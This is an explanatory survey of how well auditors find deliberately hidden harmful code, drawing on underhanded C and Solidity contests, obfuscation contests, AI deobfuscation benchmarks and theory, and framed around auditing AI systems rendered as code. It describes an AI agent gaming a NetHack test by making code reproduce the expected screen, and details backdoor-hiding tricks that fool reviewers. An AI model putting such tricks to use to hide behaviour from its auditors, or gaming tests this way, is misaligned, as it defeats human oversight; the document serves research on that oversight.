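# Auditing readable programs for hidden harmful behaviour: evidence from underhanded code contests, planted bugs and supply-chain attacks, and what it implies for AI models turned into code

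## What it means to audit a readable program

Some researchers hope to write AI systems as ordinary program code so that people can read them and find anything harmful. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) want AI coders to build "plainly coded" AI systems, one reviewable change at a time. They expect this to make it "simpler to spot backdoors" and signs that a system seeks power. A similar idea appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), another writer's account of the interpretability researcher's thinking. It likens fully understanding a neural network to running a compiler backwards, which would produce code that people can understand, though perhaps as much of it as in the whole Linux kernel.

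Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted by trial and error. A person can learn almost nothing about what a network will do by reading its weights. On the hopeful view, code is different because an auditor can search it, test one piece of it alone, and sometimes prove mathematically that it never does a certain thing. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take this view furthest in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn so well, and that once the learning is over, conventional software could do the same work and come with a machine-checked proof. The first steps toward this have been small. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned small trained networks into Python programs, and Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining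 Attention with Program Synthesis*, did the same for some components of language models.

The sceptical view is that skilled people miss harmful lines even in short, clean programs that they can read in full. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, examined about forty programs that contestants had written to miscount votes. The malicious code could be hard to find even for a reader who knew it was there and had a hint. For four of the entries, the contest's published explanation was wrong or misleading, or described an attack that was missing from the published file.

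A program's size can also make it hard to audit, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Hunting Zombies*, Bau (2026) looked at a version of the game NetHack that an AI agent had rewritten in about 130,000 lines of JavaScript. In one passage, a pony kills a zombie, and the code deletes the zombie without checking whether it has any health left. The agent had found a way to reproduce the right screen in a test. As Bau says, any reviewer would reject that passage on sight, but somebody first has to find it in the 130,000 lines. *Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (2019), a position paper in favour of turning models into code, concedes that source code nobody can comprehend is just another opaque model.

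### Source code, backdoors and triggers

Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Python, before a computer translates it into instructions it can run. In a code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change before it goes into the program, mostly to catch mistakes. In an audit, a person or another program examines the code for harmful behaviour without trusting whoever wrote it.

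A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone added on purpose and that anyone who knows about it can set off. The input or condition that sets it off, such as a password or a date, is called the trigger. The program behaves normally until the trigger occurs, so an auditor who only watches it run may miss the backdoor. For example, some of the vote-counting programs that Wheeler studied went wrong only on Election Day.

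A backdoor can depend on a single character. In 2003 somebody tried to slip one into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, by writing one equals sign where a reader would expect two. In the language C, two equals signs compare two values, while a single one overwrites the first value with the second. Nicholas Weaver, in a comment on the blog post *Underhanded C Contest* (Schneier, 2005), wrote that the line looked like error checking but gave the running process full administrator's rights. By his account, the kernel's maintainers caught it only because the change had not come through the usual chain of command. The incident shows that their procedures worked, but it is not evidence that people spot such lines by reading the code.

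The Linux line is an example of underhanded code, which looks clear and innocent but does something harmful that could pass for an honest mistake. Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest, the subject of Schneier's post, must write C code that is as readable and straightforward as they can make it and still carries out a set harmful task. Obfuscated code is also hard to audit, but reviewers can see that it is, because its author has deliberately made it difficult to understand. Wheeler left obfuscated code out of the study because reviewers who cannot follow a program can immediately refuse to trust it for that reason alone. They cannot reject underhanded code this way because it looks easy to follow.

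Refusing to approve tangled code is harder to justify when the program was extracted from a neural network. Such code can be tangled without anyone intending it, and an auditor who rejects every tangled part may end up rejecting the whole system.

Even a skilled and complete analysis of the source will also miss malicious code added by the compiler, the separate program that often translates the source into a form the computer can run. Wheeler (2009), in a dissertation on subverted compilers, explains that a compiler can insert such code.

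### Malice and accident

Much of what programmers know about finding flaws comes from looking for accidental ones. Ordinary testing does well against these because they tend to occur where people commonly make mistakes, and nobody has deliberately hidden them. A malicious author can choose where to hide a flaw based on the reviewers' habits and the testers' schedule. Veracode (2007), a security company, quoted a US Defense Science Board task force on why a serious attacker would plant a flaw rather than rely on an accidental one, which may get fixed before the attacker needs it.

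A malicious author can also pass off a planted flaw as an honest mistake. Many of the samples in Wheeler's collection copied common programming mistakes. If a reviewer finds one, the author can apologise, correct it and carry on. Automatic tools cannot tell whether the flaw was deliberate because, according to Veracode, they cannot determine the intent behind a program's logic. A person who has only the program's text can do little better.

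Intent matters a good deal for what the auditor should do next, even though a harmful line does the same harm whether or not it was deliberate. An honest mistake needs to be corrected, while a planted flaw is also a reason to distrust everything else the same author wrote. An auditor who cannot tell which one they have found doesn't know whether the job is finished.

Imitating common mistakes carries a risk for the attacker, because tools that look for those mistakes will find the imitations too. Wheeler judged that five simple countermeasures, among them compiler warnings and a ban on easily confused letters, would catch 30 of 40 samples. That figure probably overstates how well the countermeasures would work elsewhere, since Wheeler picked them after studying the samples and the contestants had not written their code with them in mind. Still, the attacker's task does seem difficult, because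 the code has to do one specific wrong thing while looking as if it does the right thing.

Arguments for readable AI have mostly been about catching accidental flaws. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, auditing is a way to catch an AI system that has learned the wrong thing, as long as the system isn't actively trying to deceive the auditor's tools. Segerie and Gédéon likewise adopt the working hypothesis that they can neglect "deep deception", roughly the possibility that an advanced AI misleads its overseers, which they consider an overrated concern. That assumption fits their plan poorly, because a very capable AI would write the code, and they would confine it to a laboratory because nobody can guarantee that it is safe. Their auditors would be reading code from an author they already distrust, so they would need evidence on how well auditors find deliberately hidden flaws rather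 than accidental bugs.

### How to read a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of harmful programs, or of planted bugs, that auditors find. A rate of 70% means little unless we know how much code the auditors had and how long they spent on it. A flaw is harder to find in 130,000 lines than in 100. The agent in Bau's example produced roughly 3,500 lines on an active day. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 17 hours to read one day's output, and 650 hours to read the finished program of 130,000 lines.

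Results also depend on what the reviewers knew. Reviewers who know that a program contains a planted bug have a reason to keep looking after the code starts to seem fine, which ordinary reviewers lack. Most of the time, ordinary reviewers are right to stop there. An experiment that warns its reviewers therefore measures performance closer to the best case.

The difficulty of the test also depends on who planted the flaw. An experimenter who inserts a few typical bugs sets an easier test than a specialist competing to fool the judges, for the reasons just given about malice. In either case, the experimenters need a correct answer key, and the mix-ups in the vote-counting contest suggest that they can't assume they have one.

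Finally, a detection rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless programs that the auditor reports as harmful. An auditor who reports every program as harmful has a perfect detection rate but does nothing to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. When harmful programs are rare, false alarms outnumber true findings even at a modest false alarm rate.

Suppose that 1 program in 1,000 is bad, that auditors flag 90% of the bad ones, and that they also flag 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 programs, 100 are bad, and the auditors flag 90 of these. The other 99,900 are harmless, and the auditors flag 4,995 of them. That makes 5,085 flagged programs, of which 90 are bad: about 1.8%. In general, if b is the share of programs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

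share of flagged programs that are bad = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Most people overestimate the chance that a positive test result is true, because they think about how good the test is and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. This is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to systems that detect computer break-ins. In the article's example, a small installation logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real attacks. Even if the detector never misses an attack and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are true from 66% to about 58%.

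The same holds for the 1,000 programs. Perfect detection would raise the share of flagged programs that are bad only from 1.8% to 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. Axelsson expects, based on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants, that most operators will have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

A low false-positive rate per line can still produce many false leads in a large program. A tool that wrongly flags one harmless line in 1,000 produces about 130 false leads over 130,000 lines, and the auditor may have to check all of them to find the one harmful line.

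Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is the right base rate for AI systems. If 1 in 10 were bad, two-thirds of the programs the same auditors flagged would be bad. But about 1.2% of the programs they passed would also be bad, compared with roughly 1 in 9,500 in the first example. Anyone deciding whether to release a single powerful system should care mostly about the risk of passing a bad one. The estimate of that risk depends on the 90% detection rate, which must come from tests on other flaws, quite possibly easier ones.

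### Adding reviewers

The natural remedy for a reviewer who misses things is a second reviewer. If each reviewer finds a given flaw with probability p, then each misses it with probability 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 30%, five reviewers find the flaw 83% of the time and ten find it 97% of the time. On these numbers a mediocre reviewer is no great problem, provided there are enough of them. (False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic. If each of five reviewers wrongly flags 5% of harmless programs, at least one of them will object to nearly a quarter of all harmless programs.)

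The formula assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. This is doubtful, because reviewers have similar training and read code in similar ways, so a flaw that fools one is likely to fool another. Wheeler describes a Python sample that relied on a symbol with a different meaning in several other programming languages. The sample would mislead only someone who knew one of those languages, but most professional programmers do. Adding more professional reviewers would therefore mostly add people who could make the same mistake.

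Suppose the average in the example is still 30%, but half of all flaws are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. Five reviewers would then find 60% of the flaws overall, compared with the 83% that the formula gives for the average. They would find only 23% of the hard flaws, and a malicious author can choose to plant a hard one.

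## The Underhanded C Contest and its successors

Since 2004 programmers have competed in public to plant flaws that readers will miss. Daniel Horn announced the first contest a few weeks before that year's US presidential election. He wanted code that looked correct but miscounted votes. *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* (Horn, 2004) drew on scandals over electronic voting and on an older contest for deliberately unreadable C code.

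Horn's rules for *The Obfuscated V contest* set a small task, which was to read a string of letters and count each K as a vote for Kerry, each B for Bush, each N for Nader and anything else as "other". Entrants could write a program that always favoured one candidate, or one that miscounted only on election day, 2 November. Horn planned to run the second type on 1 November, when they had to give the right totals. On election day the judges would read the programs, choose the one that looked most correct and run it. If it miscounted, it won; otherwise they would go on to the next. These were the vote-counting programs that Wheeler, who had also entered the contest, later studied.

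Another entrant was Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University. In the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, he recalls being impressed that somebody could make a short character-counting program fail on one particular day, so that testing would not reveal the bug. Craver started the Underhanded C Contest the following year, paid for it, and ran it from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. The prize was usually a gift certificate for $100 or $200, and entrants in the 2009 round waited until April 2013 for the results.

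Each year Craver set an ordinary programming job with a harmful twist:

- 2005: process an image, and secretly add a fingerprint to it.
- 2006: count the words in a text, but run far more slowly on one type of computer than on another.
- 2007: encrypt files with a strong method, but leave a small share of them easy to crack.
- 2008: black out a rectangle in a picture so that somebody can later restore it.
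- 2009: route airport luggage, but misdirect a bag if its record contains a certain innocent-looking comment.
- 2013: measure how closely two users of a social network are connected, and get it wrong for one special user.
- 2014: write a social network's secret surveillance code so that it tips off the person under surveillance.

The 2008 winner used very little trickery. The program worked on an image format that stores brightness as numbers in plain text, and it replaced every digit in the rectangle to be blacked out with a zero. The area looked black on screen, but a three-digit number became three zeros and a one-digit number became a single zero, so anyone who read the file as text could still tell light from dark.

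The rules for the last contest, Underhanded C Contest (2015), gave more points to short, readable entries, because it is harder to hide a bug in them. Fooling the reader's eye, for example with a letter l that looks like the digit 1, earned as many points as exploiting an obscure feature of the hardware. Entries also scored higher if the bug could pass for an honest mistake once found, and if it still looked innocent with syntax highlighting. Entrants had to explain the trick in a separate file, so that the judges could first read the program "in complete ignorance of your approach".

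### The 2015 contest: faking a warhead

Craver set the 2015 task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy some of their nuclear warheads, and each wants to be sure that the other is destroying real ones. An inspector could check by measuring the gamma rays that a warhead gives off. Plutonium and similar materials produce a spectrum, a count of rays at each energy, with peaks that are hard to imitate with other materials. But the spectrum also reveals secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree to use an "information barrier", a computer that compares the spectrum with a reference and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no".

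An inspector who could see the spectrum would notice if the answer made no sense, but with the barrier in place the inspector has to trust the program. Craver traces this problem to the late 1970s, when Gustavus Simmons found a possible weakness in a system that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed together to carry out part of the SALT II arms treaty. It was still unsolved at the time of the contest, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative stated in the announcement *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such code. Inspectors could gain some confidence in the hardware by choosing devices at random or taking them apart, but experts had not agreed on how to develop trustworthy software.

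The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* (2016) gives an example of what a cheat would gain. In the example, a country with 1,000 nuclear bombs has promised to dismantle 950. It presents 50 real ones and 900 conventional warheads, and the rigged detector passes them all as nuclear. Everyone believes the country has 50 nuclear bombs left, but it still has 950.

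Entrants had to write the function that compares the two spectra. It had to work properly on ordinary data, because a detector that was simply bad would not fool anyone. But under unusual conditions that the cheating country could arrange, it had to report a match even when the nuclear material was missing.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick. The trick relies on NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a computer produces when a calculation has no defined result, such as zero divided by zero. Comparisons such as "less than" are always false when one of the values is NaN. So if a program reports "no match" when a similarity score is below a threshold and "match" otherwise, it will report a match when the score is NaN.

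The judges marked most of these entries down. Some entrants assumed that the cheating country could feed a NaN straight into the detector, which the judges did not think feasible. Others divided without first checking for zero, which C programmers tend to notice immediately. Still others relied on conditions that were too contrived.

Concerns about realism also hurt other entries. Josh Lospinoso left one letter out of a function's name, which turned a check for infinite values into the calculation of a sine. The change is easy to overlook, but exploiting it would require giving the detector an absurdly large reading. Stephen Oman's program divided the counts by the length of the scan. If the computer's clock jumped backwards during the scan, all the counts became negative and the test always passed, but this required tampering with the clock. The Register reported that the judges disliked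 such entries because they needed too much tampering. Craver was less dismissive because inspection experts had told the judges that they could not completely rule out such interference, given who might have custody of the machines. The judges did prefer entries that the warhead itself could trigger, since these needed no further assumptions.

An entrant had to hide the flaw and also be able to use it, and many managed only to hide it. Elaborate code did not help either. Gregory Stewart's entry copied the data into a complicated structure when a simple loop would have done, and the judges found that somewhat suspicious in itself.

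### How the winning entry worked

Linus Åkesson, of Lund in Sweden, won. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) invites readers to look for the flaw in the 66 lines of source code, but thinks they are less likely to also work out how to exploit it.

The program first checks that the scan contains a reasonable amount of radiation. It then smooths both spectra and compares them using normalised correlation, a standard measure of similarity. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two counts at energy i, the similarity is

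Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²)),

which equals 1 when the spectra have exactly the same shape.

The flaw is in how the program stores numbers. A C program can store a decimal number in 4 bytes of memory or, for greater precision, in 8. Åkesson's program has two main files that use the same name for their number type. In one file, the name comes from Åkesson's own definition and means an 8-byte number. In the other, it comes from C's standard mathematics library and means a 4-byte number. When the first file passes its list of numbers to the second, the second reads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers.

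The second file reads the right number of values but assumes each is half its actual size, so it gets only halfway through the spectrum. It also misreads the values it reaches, because it treats each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. Radiation counts are whole numbers, so as long as they stay below about a million, one of the two is zero and has no effect on the similarity. The other is a heavily compressed version of the original count. Working through the bits shows that a count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

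In a toy example with only three energies, the reference spectrum has counts of 1,000, 10 and 10, and the fake has counts of 10, 10 and 10, with no peak. The correct similarity is 0.59, but the squashed numbers give 0.96, which could easily pass for a noisy match.

According to the judges' explanation, the cheating country would leave a little nuclear material in the fake and add another source that radiates in the half of the spectrum left out of the comparison. The added source gets the fake past the first check, on total radiation, without anyone having to touch the computer.

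The judges were impressed that the rest of the program is ordinary. A reader who misses the mismatch will find no other clue. No single line is wrong, because either definition would have been fine if both files had used it. A reviewer who approved the two files separately would have had little reason to object to either. This is a difficulty for Segerie and Gédéon's plan to build AI systems one reviewable change at a time, since two harmless changes can combine into a harmful program.

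A simple rule might still have exposed the trick. Wheeler suggests forbidding programmers to reuse names from common libraries for other purposes, and Åkesson's definition reused a name in this way. But Wheeler did not test the rule on this entry, and the right rule is much easier to think of after reading the solution.

### Contests in Solidity and cryptography

Solidity is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money on the Ethereum network. A backdoor in a smart contract can let its author steal other people's funds. Nick Johnson organised the first Underhanded Solidity Contest in 2017, and the team that develops the language ran it again in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The rules resemble Craver's. Judges receive the entries without names and give higher scores to short, clean code. Entrants put their explanation in a separate file so that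 judges can first read the code "without bias" (Solidity, 2022).

The call for entries to the 2017 Solidity contest, which Stalder (2017) forwarded to a mailing list, named Solidity's lead developer, Christian Reitwiessner, as one of the five judges. Many entrants reused the name of something built into the language, such as the current time, for something else. Wheeler quotes Reitwiessner as writing that the developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and were still working on a complete solution, so on this point the contest mostly confirmed a known problem. Another popular trick was to send money to a contract without triggering the code that keeps its accounts, which Reitwiessner thought would be hard to prevent by changing the language.

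The link between contest and repair was clearer in 2020. Entrants had to write a contract that its owner could upgrade, and 16 qualified. In the contract by the winner, Robert Forster, a proposed upgrade was supposed to take effect only after a month. Invisible characters in a comment reversed the direction of text on the screen, so readers saw the month and the day in the wrong order, and the upgrade could happen much earlier than they expected. In the results from Solidity (2020), Reitwiessner wrote that the only suspicious thing about the contract was that it stored a month and a day instead of an ordinary timestamp, and that the language could prevent the trick.

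Within two weeks, version 0.7.6 of the compiler began rejecting code in which text-direction characters were left unbalanced (Solidity, 2020). This stopped the winning trick, but the developers later found that a slightly different use of these characters still got through. The case also shows a limit of reading a program in full, because Forster's readers could have studied every character on their screens without seeing the program that the compiler would translate.

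The 2022 task was to write an exchange for digital assets. The winning contract, by Tynan Richards, lets the administrator raise the exchange's fee only after seven days' notice, so that users have time to withdraw their money. One statement calls two functions, one to settle the old fee and one to set the new one. Programmers would expect them to run from left to right, as they do in most languages and usually in Solidity, but in this type of statement they run from right to left. The new fee therefore applies before the contract has settled the old one, so the notice gives no protection. Because the fee has no upper limit, the administrator can take everything.

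Solidity's documentation describes this behaviour, but the contest's eight judges admitted in Heintel (2022), *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*, that none of them had spotted the trick without the explanation. Some of them find such flaws for a living. They listed seven other problems with the contract, all far less serious than the real one. They also thought that a good unit test, which checks one small part of a program, or a fuzzer, which tries very many generated inputs, would definitely have caught the trick.

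The most recent round, described by Solidity (2024), was about a new type of temporary storage, and Gerard Persoon won it.

Adam Caudill and Taylor Hornby founded a contest for cryptographic code. Caudill (2015), in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*, dates the announcement to September 2014 and the first results to March 2015, and the contest continued until 2018. Many of its winners exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself rather than quirks of the programming language, so the code did exactly what it appeared to do but the method was unsafe. Wheeler concludes that only specialists can properly review such code, and none of Wheeler's countermeasures addresses the problem, because they deal with confusing code. Anyone reading an AI system as a program could face the same difficulty, since the code may be clear while its harmful effect depends on a subject the reader doesn't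 know well enough.

A JavaScript Misdirection Contest in 2015 drew 34 valid entries, and its organiser admitted to being more likely to skip over code that had a good comment above it. A contest for Rust, a language designed to prevent many of the errors that C allows, opened in December 2016 but never published a winner or an entry. This may only mean that hardly anyone took part, so it is weak evidence that harmful code is harder to hide in Rust.

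### What the contests can and cannot measure

The contests show that harmful programs can be short and look innocent. Åkesson's program has 66 lines, uses a textbook method and could have defeated an arms treaty. It is evidence against the claims that a malicious program must look odd and that a short enough program is safe once a competent person has read it.

The contests don't show how often auditors would catch such programs, mainly because only the most successful entries become famous. Eight expert judges failed to crack the 2022 Solidity winner. Suppose that each judge read all 18 qualifying entries independently and had a 30% chance of spotting any given trick. Together, the eight would spot 94% of the tricks on average (1 − 0.7⁸). There would still be a 66% chance that at least one entry got past all of them, and such an entry would be very likely to win. An undetected winner is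 therefore to be expected even when the panel is good.

Calculating a real rate would require knowing how the judges did on every entry before they opened the explanations. The way the organisers set up the first reading would have let them record this, but the published results contain no such count. The C contest's website doesn't have all the entries either. Wheeler asked for the complete set but had not received it when the study came out.

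A count of that sort would still have overstated the judges' ability to find hidden harm, because they knew that every program was malicious and what harm it was supposed to do. In 2015 they were looking for a way to get a false "yes" out of a detector, which is a much narrower search than looking for anything harmful in a program that may be fine. One of the Solidity judges acknowledged this effect, remarking that readers might easily spot the trick in the entry that took third place in 2022, "especially in the context of an underhanded competition".

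On the other hand, the attackers were hobbyists competing for a gift certificate or at most $1,000. An intelligence service that wanted to rig a real detector could spend years on it and test its code on its own reviewers first. Contest entries may well be easier to find than a serious attacker's code. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The contests also can't give a false alarm rate, because the judges had no honest programs for comparison. Horn's rules came closest to providing some, since someone could in principle have entered an honest program, and the judges would have discovered this only by running it. The seven lesser faults in the 2022 winner show why honest programs matter. A strict auditor could rightly have refused to approve that contract for those faults alone, without finding the backdoor, but would also have had to refuse the many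 honest contracts with similar faults.

Wheeler's study of Horn's contest comes closest to a measurement because it covers nearly all the published entries, not only the winners. Wheeler found that 25 of the 40 samples relied on one of five familiar problems, such as confusing letters with digits or writing outside the memory set aside for a list. The five countermeasures would have caught 30 samples, or 31 if the compiler had not had a bug. Wheeler thought six of the remaining nine would make a human reviewer suspicious. The other three, 7.5% of the samples, would probably have got past both the countermeasures and a suspicious reader.

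Wheeler knew the answers when making these judgements, so the 7.5% is closer to an informed guess than to a miss rate. Horn's judges had given the three survivors only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 points out of 10, while the best entry in the contest got 7.3. One of the three checks for the same lower-case letter twice where it should check for the lower-case and the capital letter. The judges were scoring creativity, believability and how plausible the totals looked, and a dull typing error scores low on creativity, which would not matter to an attacker. If dull errors are what survives automatic checks, the celebrated entries may mislead auditors about what to fear most.

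Wheeler also noticed that the attacks became easier to find with practice. The samples happened to be sorted from hardest to easiest, which may fully explain this, but Wheeler suspects that reading underhanded code trains people to find it. If so, the contests may be more useful for teaching than as evidence. Craver concluded in the FAQ that the contests show a need for "more code review, not less".

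No one appears to have published a blind test in which human readers or AI models receive contest entries mixed with honest programs for the same task and have to say which are which. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a related test that uses backdoors written by AI models instead of contestants. One model adds a backdoor to a short program, and another has to decide whether the program contains one.

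Running the test on AI models now would be difficult because the best-known entries and their explanations have been on the web for years. A model that identifies Åkesson's flaw may be remembering it. The entries that Craver never published would make a fairer test.

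## Obfuscated code contests and the theory of obfuscation

Horn drew on an older contest, the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), which began in 1984. Entrants write working C programs whose purpose is as hard as possible to work out from the source code. IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* lists 22 winning entries for 2025, three of them by Yusuke Endoh, including the one titled "Most likely to shock". Gizmodo's *The World’s Weirdest Coding Contest Honors the Most Unreadable Programs* printed that program's source code and challenged readers to say what it did. It draws a Lichtenberg figure, the branching pattern that a high-voltage discharge can leave in an insulating material.

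The organisers publish every winning program in full, but most readers can learn almost nothing from the text alone. LaurieWired, a security researcher, ran entries from the previous year's contest through a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code, and then tried to predict what they did. According to Gizmodo, about half of the predictions were right. Predicting a program's purpose is much easier than auditing it, because someone can correctly say that Endoh's program draws lightning without ruling out that it does something else on one day of the year.

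All the same, these programs are an easier case than the underhanded entries for any auditor with the power to refuse unreadable code.

Not every auditor has that power. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) points out that companies obfuscate their software to protect trade secrets, and criminals do it to get past security systems. An analyst deciding whether a program found on a customer's computer is malicious therefore can't treat obfuscation as proof of malice and needs to undo it.

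### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests test how long obfuscated programs can withstand determined attack. Entrants publish a C program that encrypts or signs data using a secret key stored inside the program. Anyone may download the program, run it, alter it and try to extract the key. Companies want programs that resist such attacks because software for films and mobile payments has to keep its keys on devices that customers control. According to WhibOx contest (2019), secure programs of this kind are so hard to design that some companies rely on home-made methods and keep them secret.

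| Edition | Task | Programs | Broken | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Encryption | 94 | All | 28 days |
| 2019 | Encryption | 27 | 24 during the contest, 3 afterwards | 51 days |
| 2021 | Digital signatures | 97 | All | 35 hours |
| 2024 | Digital signatures | 47 | All | Almost 5 days |

Attackers have extracted the key from all 265 programs, usually quickly. *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of the 2017 programs lasted less than a day. Goubin and Paillier's team was the only one to break that year's winning program, which came to about 28 megabytes of code.

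Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest closed, partly because of timing. According to the organisers' results for WhibOx contest (2019), many entrants submitted just before the deadline, which left attackers only about three weeks. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) broke all three after the contest had closed, and describe how in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*.

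In 2024 a team mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recovered 46 keys, according to the scoreboard of WhibOx contest (2024). The same people had also submitted programs, which the rules forbade them to attack, so they appear to have broken every program they were allowed to attack.

These results suggest that keys are hard to hide in a program, but they are weaker evidence about auditing. Like the judges of the underhanded contests, the attackers knew what they were looking for, and they could also check whether they had found it. The programs also used their keys every time they ran, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger occurs.

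The attackers usually didn't have to understand the programs either. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) was written in part by members of the team that broke the most programs in 2021. Working out how each program functioned would have taken them far too long, so they wrote automatic attacks, which recovered the key with few exceptions. An auditor who has to say what else a program might do can't avoid working out how it functions.

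### How well AI models read obfuscated code

AI models might be able to do the slow work of understanding such code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small open models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. The students read Python or JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines and predicted the exact output for a given input. Their accuracy fell from 40% on the original code to 31% when the functions had meaningless names and a scrambled order of execution. The best model's accuracy fell from 64% to 56%.

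The students' first score is worrying on its own, because they got most answers wrong on short, unobfuscated functions. But they were not professionals, and an answer with one wrong character counted as wrong.

The most experienced students did better when the names were misleading (56%) than on the original code (40%). Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on the code's structure. The difference could also be due to chance, because the 50 students were divided among three levels of experience and five versions of the code.

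Researchers have also asked models to make obfuscated code readable again. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) covered 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs, and the models' code scored 1.72 times better for simplicity than that of earlier tools. Compiled programs are harder because compilation removes most of the names and comments. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, DeepSeek-R1's output scored 63% for similarity in meaning to the original code at the heaviest level of obfuscation. This score is not the percentage of programs it deobfuscated correctly.

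*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) used a stricter test by checking whether the recovered code worked. A model that had never trained on obfuscated programs succeeded on 58% of 1,000 samples, and on 77% after a single round of training on obfuscated examples. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity, which is better news for auditors who face standard obfuscation tools than for those who face an inventive author. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) likewise predicts that unfamiliar methods will disrupt AI agents.

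*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on more capable models. It gave nine models two small compiled programs that human analysts had already studied, and scored their explanations on seven points per program. On both programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 either beat the best human analysts or came within a point of them.

Program size is also a problem for these models. The strongest ones fetched code from all over the program and rarely went back to it, so they had to hold a lot in memory at once. Doria and colleagues therefore checked whether 4,000 real programs would fit in a model that can take in a million tokens, or word fragments. Between 1.9% and 39.1% were too big, depending on the group of programs.

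Obfuscation makes this worse by making the code longer. *CREBench* (2026), a test on cryptographic programs, left out professional obfuscation tools partly because their output is often too long for current models to read. So the models' good results are mainly on small programs or mild obfuscation. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026.

Even a perfect score for recovering working code would not show that a model is a good auditor. A recovered program counts as correct if it gives the right outputs on the researchers' tests. If the original had a backdoor and the tests didn't include the trigger, a version without the backdoor would pass.

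### What theory rules out

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a particular behaviour, such as deleting a file. This holds for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so a perfect automatic auditor is impossible.

Auditors can still use an imperfect procedure that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as they reject any program that gets this answer. Rice's theorem does not limit how many useful programs would pass, and people do prove facts about how particular programs behave.

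The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. It does not cover a neural network that takes a fixed-size input and does a fixed amount of arithmetic, because an auditor could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many to try, since even a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Rice's theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every procedure fails on some program, but not that it fails on a typical one. Factoring is similar, in that some large numbers are extremely hard to factor, but half of all numbers are even and easily divided by two. Most programmers want other people to understand their code and have no reason to write code that defeats analysis. But a malicious programmer can try to write such code deliberately, just as cryptographers choose numbers that are hard to factor. How hard such programs are to make therefore matters to an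 auditor who distrusts the author.

Cryptographers first hoped for a method that would hide everything about a program except its outputs, but Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, the method must scramble them so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled program came from.

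*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible if four assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems are true. But in 2020 the method still needed days to perform fairly simple calculations and produced enormous blocks of code (Schneier, 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*).

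Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is still impractical. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one bottleneck, but another step still takes up most of the computation. A team at the Ethereum Foundation is trying to build a usable version. Its 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists the work as 10% complete, and one goal for the year is to handle inputs of at least 64 bits, or eight characters of ordinary text. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it is an open question whether any version could withstand quantum computers, and many of the assumptions behind the current candidates have turned out to be false.

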